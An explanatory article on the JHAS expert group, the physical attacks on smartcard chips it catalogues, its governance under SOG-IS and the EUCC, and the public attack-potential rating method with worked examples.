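# The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup and the confidential sharing of smartcard attack methods

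## Smartcard chips, physical attacks and security certificates

The JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS) is a closed European group of experts who share what they know about attacks on smartcard chips. JIL stands for Joint Interpretation Library, a set of European documents on how to certify the security of particular kinds of product. A smartcard chip is a small computer, with its own processor and memory, that sits in a bank card, passport, SIM card or similar device and holds cryptographic keys. Banks and governments rely on security certificates when they choose such chips, and the certificates depend on a shared view of what an attacker can do.

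### Why a chip must keep secrets from the person holding it

Most computers that guard valuable keys sit in locked rooms, but smartcards are posted to their users. The last step before posting is personalisation. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Guidance for smartcard evaluation* (2024) describes this as the process in which the card issuer configures the card, sets its secret keys and puts it irreversibly into "user mode". After that, whoever has the card also has the keys stored inside it, whether that person is the rightful owner, a thief or someone who bought several cards to take them apart. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, 2026) refers to a "hostile environment" in its report on one such product.

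The card proves it is genuine by using its key without revealing it. A terminal sends a random number, the chip computes a reply with the key, and the terminal checks the reply. Anyone who extracts the key can compute the same replies on other hardware, and the terminal cannot detect this.

The extent of the damage then depends on how the issuer assigned keys. If each card has its own key, the attacker has copied only one card, which the issuer can block. If a whole class of cards shares a key, or each chip also holds a master key from which the others are derived, one successful attack compromises them all. A year of work, dozens of ruined chips and a rented laboratory would not be worthwhile for one bank card with a spending limit, but might be for ten million cards. Good designs avoid shared secrets where possible, though this is harder when two devices need the same key to check each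 other offline.

### Three families of physical attack

In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip package and touches or alters the circuit. The attacker uses probing stations, electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which are tools from semiconductor failure analysis. A focused ion beam can cut and add wires at nanometre scale. With these tools, an attacker can read a signal inside the chip, force it to a chosen value, read out memory or reconstruct part of the design.

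Fault injection uses a voltage glitch, a laser or an electromagnetic pulse to cause an error in a running chip at a moment useful to the attacker. The chip may skip a security check or produce a wrong cryptographic result from which the attacker can calculate the key.

In a side-channel attack, the chip runs normally. The attacker measures the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions while it uses the key, then works out the key by statistically analysing many measurements.

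The attacks differ greatly in price and time. In *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard*, a tutorial from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, Lomne (2016) estimated that an ion beam or electron microscope cost $100,000 to $1 million, and that invasive attacks took months or years without the chip's layout. A station for voltage glitches cost several thousand dollars, and one for laser or electromagnetic faults several tens of thousands. These are 2016 prices, but the order of the three probably still holds. Side-channel attacks mainly require time, and how much depends on the chip's defences. In one of Lomne's training examples, the first attack on an encryption unit with no countermeasures takes 10,000 measurements, or about three hours. In another, the unit has an irregular clock and hides its intermediate values behind random numbers, and the first attack takes a million measurements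 over seven days.

Real attacks often combine methods from different families. Chip makers build in light detectors, voltage detectors and a shield of fine wires over the circuit. Lomne treats disabling such a sensor as usually only part of an attack, since the attacker still has to extract the secret by other means. An attacker might use an ion beam to remove a light detector and then switch to a much cheaper laser. Laser attacks often require opening the chip's package too, even though nothing touches the wiring, so the line between invasive attacks and the rest is blurred.

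### From chip to certificate

Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, is the international standard for evaluating and certifying the security of IT products. It divides the work among a vendor, an evaluation laboratory and a certification body.

Infineon, a German chip maker, wanted a certificate for a 32-bit security controller for smartcards. Every evaluation for such a certificate starts from a security target, a document that defines the product, the threats it faces and the protection claimed for it. TÜV Informationstechnik, a laboratory in Essen, evaluated the chip against that document and finished on 18 December 2025. BSI, as certification body, checked the laboratory's work and issued a five-year certificate on 17 February 2026 (BSI, 2026).

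The vendor gives the laboratory design documents, source code and samples, which is more help than an outside attacker would have. According to Herbst's lecture *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*, given at Graz University of Technology, an evaluator can ideally also get special test interfaces, control over the chip's random numbers, and the ability to switch individual countermeasures on and off. Evaluators call a chip with known secrets or disabled protections an open sample. All this help saves months of reverse engineering, but a successful attack in the laboratory doesn't show whether somebody without it could do the same.

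According to the Joint Interpretation Library guidance, the evaluators then decide which attacks to try, starting with a list of all the smartcard attacks they know from the state of the art and their own research. They remove attacks that the chip's countermeasures clearly defeat, add others based on the source code, and adapt the rest to the product. They keep an attack on the list if they are in doubt. To skip a well-known attack, the laboratory must give a reason that the certification body accepts.

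A certified chip has no application software, so developers must add it before the chip can work as a passport or bank card. They add software in layers, and a composite evaluation lets them build on the chip's certificate instead of restarting the evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library guidance recommends evaluating the chip first, then the operating system on the chip, then the application. Testing the software without the chip would help show that the software is correct, but would leave the robustness of the whole product uncertain.

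CardOS, a smartcard operating system from Eviden, went through this process. It runs on a different Infineon chip, which was already certified. The same Essen laboratory evaluated the chip and operating system together with a passport application and an electronic-signature application, and BSI certified the combination on 23 June 2026.

The two evaluations often happen in different laboratories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) therefore requires the laboratory that tested the chip to share the relevant information with the one that tests the composite product, and the certification bodies have to do the same. The second laboratory relies on the first one's testing, so if the first missed an attack on the chip, every product built on that chip can be vulnerable to it.

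### Who pays and who sees what

The party that wants the certificate usually pays for the evaluation. The Joint Interpretation Library guidance calls this party the sponsor, which may be the developer, the card issuer or an independent customer. The sponsor also chooses the laboratory and negotiates the price and timetable with it. Certification bodies differ in what they charge. Lomne noted that in 2016 France treated certification as a free public service, even for foreign companies. BSI charges fees under a federal ordinance.

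This gives a laboratory a commercial reason to be lenient with its customer. The certification body is the main check on this. BSI monitors each evaluation to keep interpretations and ratings uniform. For certificates at the higher assurance level, the European Commission also requires experts from other certification bodies to assess the issuing body at least every five years. When the assessment covers smartcards, they examine the laboratory as well. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these checks work because most of the evidence is confidential.

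The laboratory sees nearly everything, and the certification body sees the laboratory's reports and can ask for more. A company that puts software on somebody else's chip may see less, because the chip maker can withhold parts of the chip's security target from the sponsor if they would expose proprietary design. The public gets the certificate and a certification report. Since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) took effect at the end of December 2025, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, must publish the security target too. The document list reproduced in sec-certs' *CardOS V6.0 ID R1.2* marks the user guidance and the summary of the laboratory's technical report as confidential.

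Details of attacks are shared the least widely. A certificate holder who confirms a serious weakness reports it to the certification body. The report has restricted distribution and may describe how to exploit the weakness. The European Commission requires the certification body to leave those details out when it informs the national authority.

### Vulnerability analysis and the meaning of AVA_VAN.5

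Certificates carry two ratings that are easy to confuse. The evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, describes the depth and rigour of the whole evaluation. Lomne explains that five of its six classes of requirements check whether the product conforms to its specification, and only vulnerability assessment checks whether it withstands attack. Vulnerability assessment is also rated separately, on the AVA_VAN scale from 1 to 5. Infineon's new controller has EAL6 and CardOS has EAL4, but both have AVA_VAN.5, so both must resist equally strong attackers.

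The table draws on the Joint Interpretation Library guidance for how laboratories search, on Lomne for the attackers, and on the European Commission for the two assurance levels of the EUCC, the European Union's Common Criteria scheme.

| Level | How the laboratory searches for weaknesses | Attack potential the product must resist | EUCC assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Survey | No rating | Substantial |
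| AVA_VAN.2 | Analysis | Basic | Substantial |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis | Enhanced-basic | High |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis | Moderate | High |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical analysis | High | High |

"Attack potential" is a score for the effort an attack takes, which evaluators work out from a public rating guide. A chip can pass at AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory breaks it. The chip fails if the successful attack's score falls within the range the chip is supposed to resist. If the score is above that range, the attack counts as a "residual vulnerability" and the certificate can still go ahead. An AVA_VAN.5 certificate therefore means that none of the attacks the laboratory considered both succeeded and scored within the range the chip is supposed to resist.

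So the result depends heavily on which attacks the laboratory considered. Suppose two laboratories test the same chip, and only one knows of a new way to bypass its shield. That laboratory may fail the chip while the other passes it, and the sponsor is free to choose between them. The better-informed laboratory could lose business as a result. Vendors also need to know early which attacks a chip will face, because it takes years to design. A claim to resist known attacks means little until laboratories, vendors and certification bodies agree on which attacks are known.

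Under the Joint Interpretation Library guidance, laboratories should know a state of the art that is "not always published", so they can't rely on the academic literature alone. The state of the art also keeps changing. BSI warns that its certificate describes the product on the day of issue, and recommends regular reassessment, for example every year, where others build on the result. ENISA advises laboratories to use the latest endorsed drafts of the attack-rating documents even before they formally apply. The smartcard industry uses JHAS to keep this shared knowledge of attacks up to date.

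### SOG-IS, the JIL and the EUCC

Agreement matters all the more because European countries accept each other's certificates. They have done so since March 1998 under the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS) agreement, which its members extended to Common Criteria in 1999. BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* explains that the 2010 version limited general recognition to EAL4 and allowed higher levels only in defined technical domains, such as "smart cards and similar devices". According to BSI, a working group of certification bodies maintains the JIL, and with it the common interpretation of the standard on which that recognition depends. The EUCC is now replacing these arrangements. The European Commission adopted the EUCC regulation on 31 January 2024, and it has applied since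 27 February 2025. The regulation takes over much of the SOG-IS material, including the smartcard rating guide. It also requires an agreed evaluation method for the type of product before an AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 certificate can be issued, unless a national authority approves an exception. National schemes had another year to finish work already under way, but atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that they have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026.

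## The attacks subgroup: its origin, members and present legal position

Mutual recognition assumes that laboratories in different countries give the same attack roughly the same score. Common Criteria alone doesn't ensure this, because the standard has to suit firewalls and databases as well as chips. Tony Boswell, an evaluator who had worked on smartcard interpretation since 1995, wrote in a 2012 abstract for CARDIS's *Workshop on Physical Attacks* that the generic requirements give all evaluations a common structure but do less to make results consistent over time and between laboratories. They also leave open whether an evaluation covers attacks close to the state of the art. JHAS and its predecessors spent years adding the missing detail, which took what Boswell called an "unprecedented level of collaboration".

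### From an industry group to a JIL subgroup

JHAS grew out of the International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI). Alain Merle, technical manager of an evaluation laboratory at the French research institute CEA-Leti, spoke for the group at the seventh International Common Criteria Conference in 2006. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, he described ISCI as an informal group of the industry's major actors: chip and card vendors, software developers, evaluation laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. He added that the JIL now managed it under the name JHAS. Vendors were therefore in the group from the start, before it had an official link.

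Merle also explained that smartcards needed their own way of scoring attacks because researchers attack them intensively, the state of the art advances very quickly, and a powerful attack isn't necessarily expensive. ISCI wanted a common interpretation of the standard and comparable results across countries, certification bodies and laboratories. The group had already revised its scoring table after years of use.

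The name ISCI survived for a separate group, ISCI WG-1, which interprets Common Criteria for secure chips, while JHAS deals with attacks. Eurosmart, a Brussels association that represents the digital security industry, has run both. Eurosmart's *Committees and Task forces* lists two jobs for JHAS, providing guidance on the rating method and monitoring state-of-the-art attack paths. Elsewhere Eurosmart credits its community with initiating the SOG-IS technical groups. This fits Merle's account of an industry group that the JIL took over, although Merle did not mention Eurosmart.

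JHAS proposes the criteria for evaluating chips, and the Joint Interpretation Working Group (JIWG), the certification bodies' group that maintains the JIL, approves them. *組込システムに対するセキュリティ評価技術の研究開発* (2010), a poster on evaluating embedded systems from the Japanese research institute AIST, describes this procedure.

### Members and rules

Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup* is undated but describes a more recent arrangement than Merle does. Eurosmart calls JHAS an "industry-led expert group" that comes from SOG-IS, and says that Eurosmart operates it. Its experts come from SOG-IS certification bodies, other certification schemes with a liaison, evaluation laboratories, developers and end users. Its director is Laurent Di Russo of the European chip maker STMicroelectronics. Eurosmart does not give a list of members, admission rules or terms of confidentiality.

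GlobalPlatform, an industry standards body with its own attack experts, publishes its entry rules without publishing any attacks. According to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), it limits each member to two participants and asks them for suitable expertise, a non-disclosure agreement and a public key for encrypted messages. JHAS very likely has similar rules, since it handles a confidential catalogue, but this is an inference.

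A few participants can be identified from talks and official pages. They include Merle's laboratory and that of T-Systems, a German IT company whose employee Thomas Schröder presented example ratings on the group's behalf. The two early public speakers for JHAS came from laboratories and its more recent director comes from a vendor, but three people are too few to show that control of the group has shifted.

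The best-documented link outside Europe is with Japan. AIST explained on its 2010 poster that Europe had a monopoly on evaluating chips, and that Japanese companies faced a large barrier because a European group set the criteria. Japan therefore organised its own industry group, with a liaison to JHAS. *Supply Chain Security* (Yoshida, June 2026) still presented collaboration with Europe as the basis of Japan's work on chip security.

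Japan needed more than a liaison with the group to start evaluating chips. The country's certification body, the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), trained in hardware vulnerability analysis at European laboratories, according to IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]*. IPA also sponsored a test smartcard, which the company Trusted Labs developed, to check whether a candidate laboratory could carry out the attacks. Japan used this card to accredit its first hardware laboratory in 2012, as Hashimoto and Chetali (2013) reported. AIST's poster had shown the liaison with JHAS two years earlier, so much of the knowledge may be practical skill that people don't learn from meetings or documents.

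### What members gain and give up

IPA (2016) makes the one direct comparison between discussions in JHAS and public talks. The agency reported on Black Hat Europe 2015, a large security conference, and found the few talks there on chip hardware and self-driving cars superficial compared with the discussions in JHAS and its sister group for payment terminals. This is one agency's opinion of one conference, and most specialists in chip attacks publish elsewhere. A comparison with academic conferences would probably have been less favourable to JHAS.

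Chip vendors probably benefit mainly from early warning, because a vendor that first learns of an attack during an evaluation may have to redesign its chip. Vendors can also argue about how difficult an attack really is. But they discuss weaknesses in front of competitors, a risk the group has tried to limit. Schröder explained in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards* that the example ratings use theoretical designs with publicly known countermeasures, partly to protect the hardware developers.

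The choice is harder for laboratories, because a new attack method is a commercial asset that took months to develop, and a laboratory that shares it loses its lead. However, a laboratory that fails chips with a method nobody else uses can drive customers away. Once the group has accepted the attack, every laboratory should be testing for it, so the discoverer loses less business by being strict. Laboratories also benefit from hearing about requirements early. Applus+, a Spanish testing company, told ENISA (2025) that membership of the group that drafted the EUCC had given it early access and time to prepare. JHAS presumably offers laboratories a similar advantage on attacks.

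A certification body has to judge reports from several laboratories and accept certificates from other countries. A common scale makes both easier, and the meetings give its staff access to expertise that a small public agency could hardly afford. In return, the body gives up some freedom of judgement. If it thinks an attack is much easier than the group does, it can still tell its own laboratories so, but its national vendors will complain that they face a tougher test than their rivals abroad.

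Card issuers bear much of the loss when an attack works in the field, so they have the clearest interest in strict ratings. Taking part requires little of them beyond staff time and keeping what they hear confidential. Merle's "service providers" and Eurosmart's "end users" would both cover banks and government agencies. It isn't clear how many attend or whether they have enough hardware expertise to contradict a chip vendor.

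All of this depends on members bringing their attacks to the meetings. Eurosmart's description of JHAS includes no duty to report them, so a vendor or laboratory may be free to keep a discovery secret until it suits them to share it.

### When vendors help rate the attacks

Chip vendors help rate how difficult chips are to attack. A high-scoring attack doesn't block a certificate, so a vendor with a vulnerable chip has a reason to argue that an attack needs more time, rarer equipment or better-trained people than it does. The vendor could also argue that the attack is still only of research interest, which would keep it out of evaluations for another year or two.

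Di Russo directs the group on rating attacks and also needs good results under those ratings. According to ENISA's profile, Di Russo leads the department at STMicroelectronics that gets its secure connectivity products certified, and the team manages more than 50 certifications. There is no public evidence that anyone has misused this position. Anyone with enough experience to lead such a group would probably work for a vendor, a laboratory or a certification body, all of which have their own interests.

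Competition between vendors is one check. A vendor whose chip resists a new attack wants the attack to count in evaluations, because its rivals will then have to catch up. This check works poorly when an attack affects nearly everyone's chips, since the vendors then share an interest in a lenient rating or a slow introduction. Laboratories could object, but they may be reluctant to because vendors are their customers.

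The certification bodies, which already oversee individual evaluations, are therefore the most important check. They don't sell chips, they have their own members in JHAS, and they had the final say over its proposals through the JIWG. Schröder told the conference audience that the aim was comparable ratings from different laboratories, "controlled by the certification bodies". A laboratory also has to demonstrate an attack on the actual product to show that a rating from the group's examples applies.

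How well this works depends on whether certification bodies have enough expertise of their own. IPA had to learn hardware attacks from European laboratories, and a newer or smaller agency may have to trust the experts it is supposed to supervise. JHAS publishes no minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether or how often a certification body has overruled the vendors.

Letting vendors contribute evidence while others settle the rating seems a better compromise than keeping them out of the discussion. Excluding them would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also remove the people who know the chips best, and vendors would learn of new attacks later. The official procedure as written resembles this compromise, though in practice much depends on who does the drafting.

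### A new association for the EUCC

JHAS belonged to SOG-IS, so the EUCC raised the question of who would be responsible for the group once certificates were no longer issued under the old agreement. An ENISA working group on maintaining the scheme proposed an Information Sharing and Analysis Centre (ISAC), an association in which organisations pool security knowledge. According to *EU Common Criteria (EUCC) Certification Scheme*, Eurosmart's comments on the draft regulation, the ISAC was meant to continue the JIL working groups. Eurosmart complained that the draft mentioned only subgroups of the European Cybersecurity Certification Group (ECCG), which consists of national authorities, and feared that private experts would have little reason to take part.

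The new association was slow to start. When the Commission adopted the EUCC, Eurosmart (2024) was still asking for "concrete steps" on maintenance, and Eurosmart (2025) listed support for establishing the EUCC ISAC among its priorities for the year. In December 2025, ENISA dated the ISAC's legal structure under Belgian law to early 2024. Both accounts can be right, since an association may exist legally well before its working groups meet.

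The ISAC had about 50 members by the time of ENISA's account. Its administrator, Pierre-Jean Verrando, told ENISA that the ISAC drafts and updates technical documents for the EUCC, and that an ECCG subgroup reviews them. He said the ISAC already had mandates to work on state-of-the-art documents, the category that includes the public rating guide. ENISA calls the ISAC independent and industry-led, but it is close to Eurosmart. A conference notice that Eurosmart shared in February 2024 introduced Verrando as Eurosmart's director general.

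The Commission was more cautious about the ISAC's role. Camille Dornier, a Commission legal officer who works on the scheme, said in the same ENISA publication that the ECCG subgroup was still exploring how to work with outside stakeholders, and that the ISAC "could" be "one option" for private companies. Verrando had described work already under way, so the ISAC may have been drafting documents before the authorities had settled its official role.

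Companies that want to join must certify a product in Europe under the EUCC, or be preparing to, and must meet further requirements on motivation and experience. The product rule is probably meant only for vendors, because it would otherwise exclude evaluation laboratories, which have no products to certify. The ISAC's statutes provide for laboratories and certification bodies in at least one of its groups, and Verrando also invited end users and other organisations to join. The rule could still exclude a chip maker that sells and certifies only outside Europe, and such a company might know of attacks that the members don't.

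The division of labour looks much as it did under SOG-IS, with experts drafting and public authorities deciding. Verrando saw "no real difference" between the two from a policy perspective. However, the law adds a step for state-of-the-art documents that the EUCC regulation refers to. Dornier explained that a new or updated one must go through the same procedure as a change to the regulation itself, including a committee of member states. Guidance documents don't have to go through this procedure.

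### Whether JHAS has moved

The 2026 International Common Criteria Conference in Rome scheduled a session on ISCI's transition for 30 September. According to ICCC's *ISCI ISAC 2026* (2026), ISCI's membership now follows Article 6 of the EUCC ISAC's statutes and comprises developers, laboratories, certification bodies, other schemes and organisations that use the products. Other certification schemes may use ISCI's work, but they need formal authorisation from the ECCG or ENISA to be recognised as doing so.

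Its leadership carried over too. Eurosmart's *International Security Certification Initiative (ISCI WG-1)* names Gordon Caffrey of NXP, a Dutch chip maker, as director and calls the group a "legal entity of Eurosmart". The ICCC's Rome programme lists him as chairman of the "EUCC ISCI ISAC" and as a certifier at TrustCB, a Dutch certification body. That he moved from a vendor to a certification body and still led the group suggests that the field is small.

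For JHAS the evidence points in different directions:

- Up to at least July 2025, Eurosmart's website menu showed JHAS and ISCI WG-1 together under "Operated by Eurosmart".
- By late November 2025, Eurosmart had removed that heading and both groups from the menu. A later version of the menu from Eurosmart doesn't include them either.
- On 19 December 2025 ENISA updated its web page for the public rating guide. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) still credits the "JHAS of the SOG-IS".
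- In June 2026 Yoshida's slides still placed JHAS under the JIWG of SOG-IS.
- The Rome programme for autumn 2026 had a session on ISCI in the ISAC but none on JHAS.

JHAS's present legal position is uncertain, but it has probably moved to the ISAC or is moving there. The ISAC was meant to continue the JIL working groups, and JHAS disappeared from Eurosmart's menu together with a group that did move. ENISA and Yoshida label JHAS as a SOG-IS group, but this is weaker evidence because both may have reused older descriptions. However, Eurosmart may only have been tidying its website, and none of these sources states that JHAS has joined the ISAC.

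The position was not very clear before the EUCC either. Eurosmart described JHAS as a SOG-IS group that it operated, but Eurosmart's *Addressing Security Standardisation Challenges in the EU* lists JHAS among the external organisations with which one of Eurosmart's committees has liaisons. An informal group can't easily sign a non-disclosure agreement or sue a member who leaks a document, so a legal entity has to do this for it. If JHAS joins the ISAC, the Belgian association could take on that role, and members might have to sign new agreements before the restricted catalogue is transferred.

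### Restricted documents and the revised Cybersecurity Act

The law behind the EUCC may change as well. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which provides the framework for EU certification schemes. *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (European Commission, 2026) describes the framework's implementation as "stalled" and aims to make schemes faster to develop, easier to maintain and more transparent. Philippe Blot, who helps run certification at ENISA, had earlier told the agency's interviewers that the existing Act gave too little weight to maintaining schemes. At the time, the EUCC had already needed one amendment, a second was due at the end of 2025, and work on a third had begun.

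Such a procedure is too slow for attack methods, which can change within months. The proposal would rely more on technical specifications, which the authorities could update without amending the regulation. ENISA would publish them on its website, except where security concerns justify restricted access. Eurosmart's *Response to the Public Consultation* (May 2026) welcomes both the faster procedure and the exception. It gives attack catalogues as its example of material that "must remain appropriately protected", because they describe attack methods.

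The exception would let an attack catalogue become an official part of a certification scheme without becoming public. There are good reasons for secrecy, since cards stay in use for years after an attack becomes known and many can't be repaired. But a new chip maker outside the group might have to meet a specification it isn't allowed to read, and would learn about some attacks only when its laboratory tried them. Whether that happens depends on who gets access, so the entry rules of the ISAC and its groups would matter more than they do now.

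Eurosmart also wants ENISA to build on existing groups and names the EUCC ISAC as one to preserve. It says ENISA should set up its own working groups mainly where no established group exists, and should choose experts primarily for their technical competence. Both requests are reasonable given how few people understand these attacks. Granting them would also leave much of the drafting with an association of Eurosmart's own industry, so Eurosmart has an interest in the outcome.

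Some of Eurosmart's other requests would strengthen supervision. It wants member states to keep a central role in reviewing technical specifications. It also objects to a change in how certification bodies assess one another. The 2019 Act explicitly requires peers to check whether a body that issues high-level certificates has the appropriate technical expertise, and Eurosmart points out that the proposal no longer mentions this. Without this check, a certification body could approve ratings it can't judge, and vendors would have more influence over the result.

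Eurosmart asks for a record of how stakeholders' input affects a scheme, as long as sensitive information stays confidential. If the authorities kept such a record for attack ratings, they could publish who took part in a revision, when it happened and whether certification bodies disagreed with vendors, without describing any attacks.

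## The public rating guide and the restricted catalogue

JHAS contributes to two documents. The public rating guide explains how to score the effort an attack takes, and anyone can download it. The restricted catalogue describes the attacks themselves.

### What each document contains

The current guide is version 2 of ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). The national authorities in the ECCG endorsed its text in March 2025, although the Commission could still change it before adoption. ENISA posted the final version in December 2025 and lists it as the applicable one. By July 2026 ENISA had posted no newer version.

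The endorsed text defines six factors that make an attack harder, assigns points to each, and sorts 32 kinds of tool into price classes. It also outlines nine classes of attack:

- physical attacks on the circuit
- ways around sensors and filters
- perturbation, which is another name for fault injection
- recovery of keys from faulty results
- side-channel attacks
- misuse of the chip's test functions
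- attacks on the random number generator
- software attacks
- attacks on the separation between applications on one card

Laboratories must consider at least these nine for every product.

The outlines are uneven. The two software classes take up about 12 of the 18 pages, while physical attacks get half a page. That half page describes what an attacker can achieve, but not how to get past any particular defence. Software attacks on cards rely largely on published specifications, so there is probably less to gain from keeping them secret.

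The restricted catalogue contains the detail missing from the public guide. ENISA refers readers who want "more detailed descriptions and examples" to the certification bodies, which can also provide reference ratings, but it doesn't say who qualifies to receive this material. Laboratories that evaluate smartcards almost certainly have the catalogue, since they would struggle to rate attacks consistently without the reference examples. Vendors in JHAS have probably seen it too. An academic researcher or a chip maker outside the group would have to persuade a certification body to share it.

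The best public description of the catalogue is a talk Schröder gave in 2006. He listed eleven attack classes from the catalogue, then titled "Attack Methods for Smartcards and Related Products", and presented example ratings based on it. For most of the examples, he covered the attack's effect, the skill and tools it takes, its score, the evidence a laboratory must produce to justify the score, and countermeasures that would raise it. For an attack that probes internal wires, the laboratory had to capture the signal on one line and show that it could reach the others. The catalogue's own entries may follow a similar pattern, but this is a guess based on one talk.

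A reader with only the public guide can score an attack they already know about, but cannot find out which attacks a laboratory had to try or how JHAS would score them.

The scoring method has spread beyond European chip certificates. GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026) states that its experts rate attacks with the JHAS method from the EUCC document. A draft European standard, *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), uses the same attacker scale for AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5.

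### Two phases and six factors

The general Common Criteria method scores an attack once, but the smartcard guide scores it in two phases because certificate users need to know both how hard the attack is to develop and how hard it is to repeat after someone publishes the instructions.

Identification is the work of creating the attack and showing that it succeeds on the product. It is supposed to produce a step-by-step script. Exploitation is the work of a different attacker who follows the script on another copy of the product. Laboratories often estimate this second phase instead of carrying it out. ENISA calls it a worst case to assume that the first attacker shares everything, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves.

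The table gives the points from the 2025 text. The numbers in each row follow the order of the levels.

| Factor | Levels | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour, under a day, under a week, under a month, over a month, over four months | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert, multiple expert | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
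| Knowledge of the product | Public, restricted, sensitive, critical, critical+ | 0, 2, 4, 6, 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, not practical |
| Access to samples | Under 10, under 30, under 100, over 100 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None, standard, specialised, bespoke, multiple bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | Public or not needed, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Not allowed |

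Time, samples and equipment score more points in exploitation than in identification, because an attack that needs a month and an expensive machine for every card is a much smaller threat than one that needs them once. Expertise and product knowledge mostly score fewer points in exploitation, since the script already contains much of what the first attacker had to work out.

**Elapsed time** means the attacker's time. An evaluator rarely spends more than three months attacking a product, so the laboratory has to estimate anything longer. It can use the level for attacks over four months only if its measurements support the extrapolation. An attack that takes too long counts as "not practical", and the limit depends on how the issuer uses the card. Even a week is too long if each card has its own keys and the issuer blocks a lost card within days, but an attack that takes a year may still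 be worthwhile if the card holds keys for the whole system. ENISA suggests a general figure of three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards.

Expertise depends on whether the attacker can adapt. A proficient attacker follows existing procedures and adjusts settings as a manual describes. An expert can reproduce a newly published attack or invent one. Skill with a difficult machine can be enough, so anyone who operates an advanced focused ion beam counts as an expert even if the attack is well known. "Multiple expert" requires expert skill in clearly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation.

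The rating guide classifies knowledge of the product by how well the developer protects the information. Restricted information goes to other companies under a non-disclosure agreement, while only a few individuals know critical+ information. A vendor can therefore raise the score of an attack on its chip by guarding the design more closely, without changing the chip. This makes sense as long as the protection works, which site audits are supposed to check. A leak of design files could also lower the score of every attack that depends on them.

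**Access to samples** counts how many copies of the product the attacker needs, for example because the attack destroys some of them. The number becomes "not practical" at a limit that depends on *n*, the number of products the vendor expects to make:

- for identification, 2,000 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower
- for exploitation, 500 samples or *n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), whichever is lower

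With 20,000 products the limits are 1,025 and 248. With a million, the fixed limits of 2,000 and 500 apply.

The **Equipment** rating depends mainly on the purchase price of each tool, new or refurbished. Tools up to €10,000 are standard, those between €10,000 and €200,000 are specialised, and more expensive ones are bespoke. Normally only the most demanding tool counts. If separate steps need clearly different specialised benches, the laboratory rates them together as bespoke. Benches for side-channel and fault attacks are too similar for this, and using both adds only one point. ENISA lets laboratories reconsider the bespoke rating where an attacker could rent time on an expensive machine.

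### From points to a pass or fail

The laboratory adds up both columns and compares the total with five bands.

| Total | The product resists attackers with | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | – |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate attack potential | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High attack potential | AVA_VAN.5 |

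An attack rated "not practical" on any factor goes in the top band, whatever its other points. For a chip to pass at AVA_VAN.5, every successful attack without such a rating must score at least 31.

Suppose a laboratory breaks a chip with an ion beam. Identifying the attack takes over a month (5 points), an expert (5), restricted information (2), between 10 and 30 samples (1) and bespoke equipment (5), for a total of 18. Repeating it takes under a month (6), an expert (4), fewer than ten samples (0) and the same equipment (6), for a total of 16. The combined score is 34, so the chip passes even though the laboratory extracted its secret.

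If the secret is a master key that every chip of this type shares, the first attacker can put it in the script, and nobody has to attack a second chip. ENISA therefore awards no exploitation points. The total for the same attack on the same circuit falls from 34 to 18, and the chip fails badly.

The total is less exact than it looks because each level covers a wide range. A laboratory that estimates five weeks instead of three for both phases adds four points, which decides whether the vendor gets its certificate when the total would otherwise be just below 31. The laboratory has to justify its values in its confidential report, and the developer may challenge them. If they can't agree, the certification body decides. The reference ratings in the restricted catalogue matter most in these disputes because they show which level other laboratories chose for a similar attack.

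### Open samples and the lower of two scores

An open sample can save a laboratory a great deal of work. When an evaluator searches the chip for a point where a laser causes a useful fault, the finished product may permanently disable itself after detecting a few attempts. On an open sample, the evaluator can search using test software that leaves out these defences, then try the best spots on the finished product.

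A real attacker may not have an open sample, so the laboratory calculates two scores. The first is for the attack the laboratory carried out, with points added for how well the vendor protects its open samples. The second is an estimate of what an attacker would need without one. The lower score counts, on the reasoning that an attacker will take the easier route, which may include stealing an open sample or bribing somebody who has one.

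A power analysis from Schröder's talk shows the effect. The laboratory used an open sample worth 4 points and collected at least 100,000 measurements in under a month. The attack scored 17 for identification and 10 for exploitation, or 27 in total. If an attacker without the open sample needed over a month for identification and nothing else changed, the attack would lose the 4 points for the sample and earn 5 points for time instead of 3. This second score, 25, would be the final result.

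The rule has an exception. In some side-channel attacks, the attacker must first learn how a chip behaves with known keys, which may be possible only with an open sample. Such an attack counts as not practical, and the chip passes against it, if the attack isn't practical without the sample, the sample isn't publicly available, and the developer formally asserts that users can't reach the same function on a product in the field. If the developer changes this statement, the evaluators must reassess the product.

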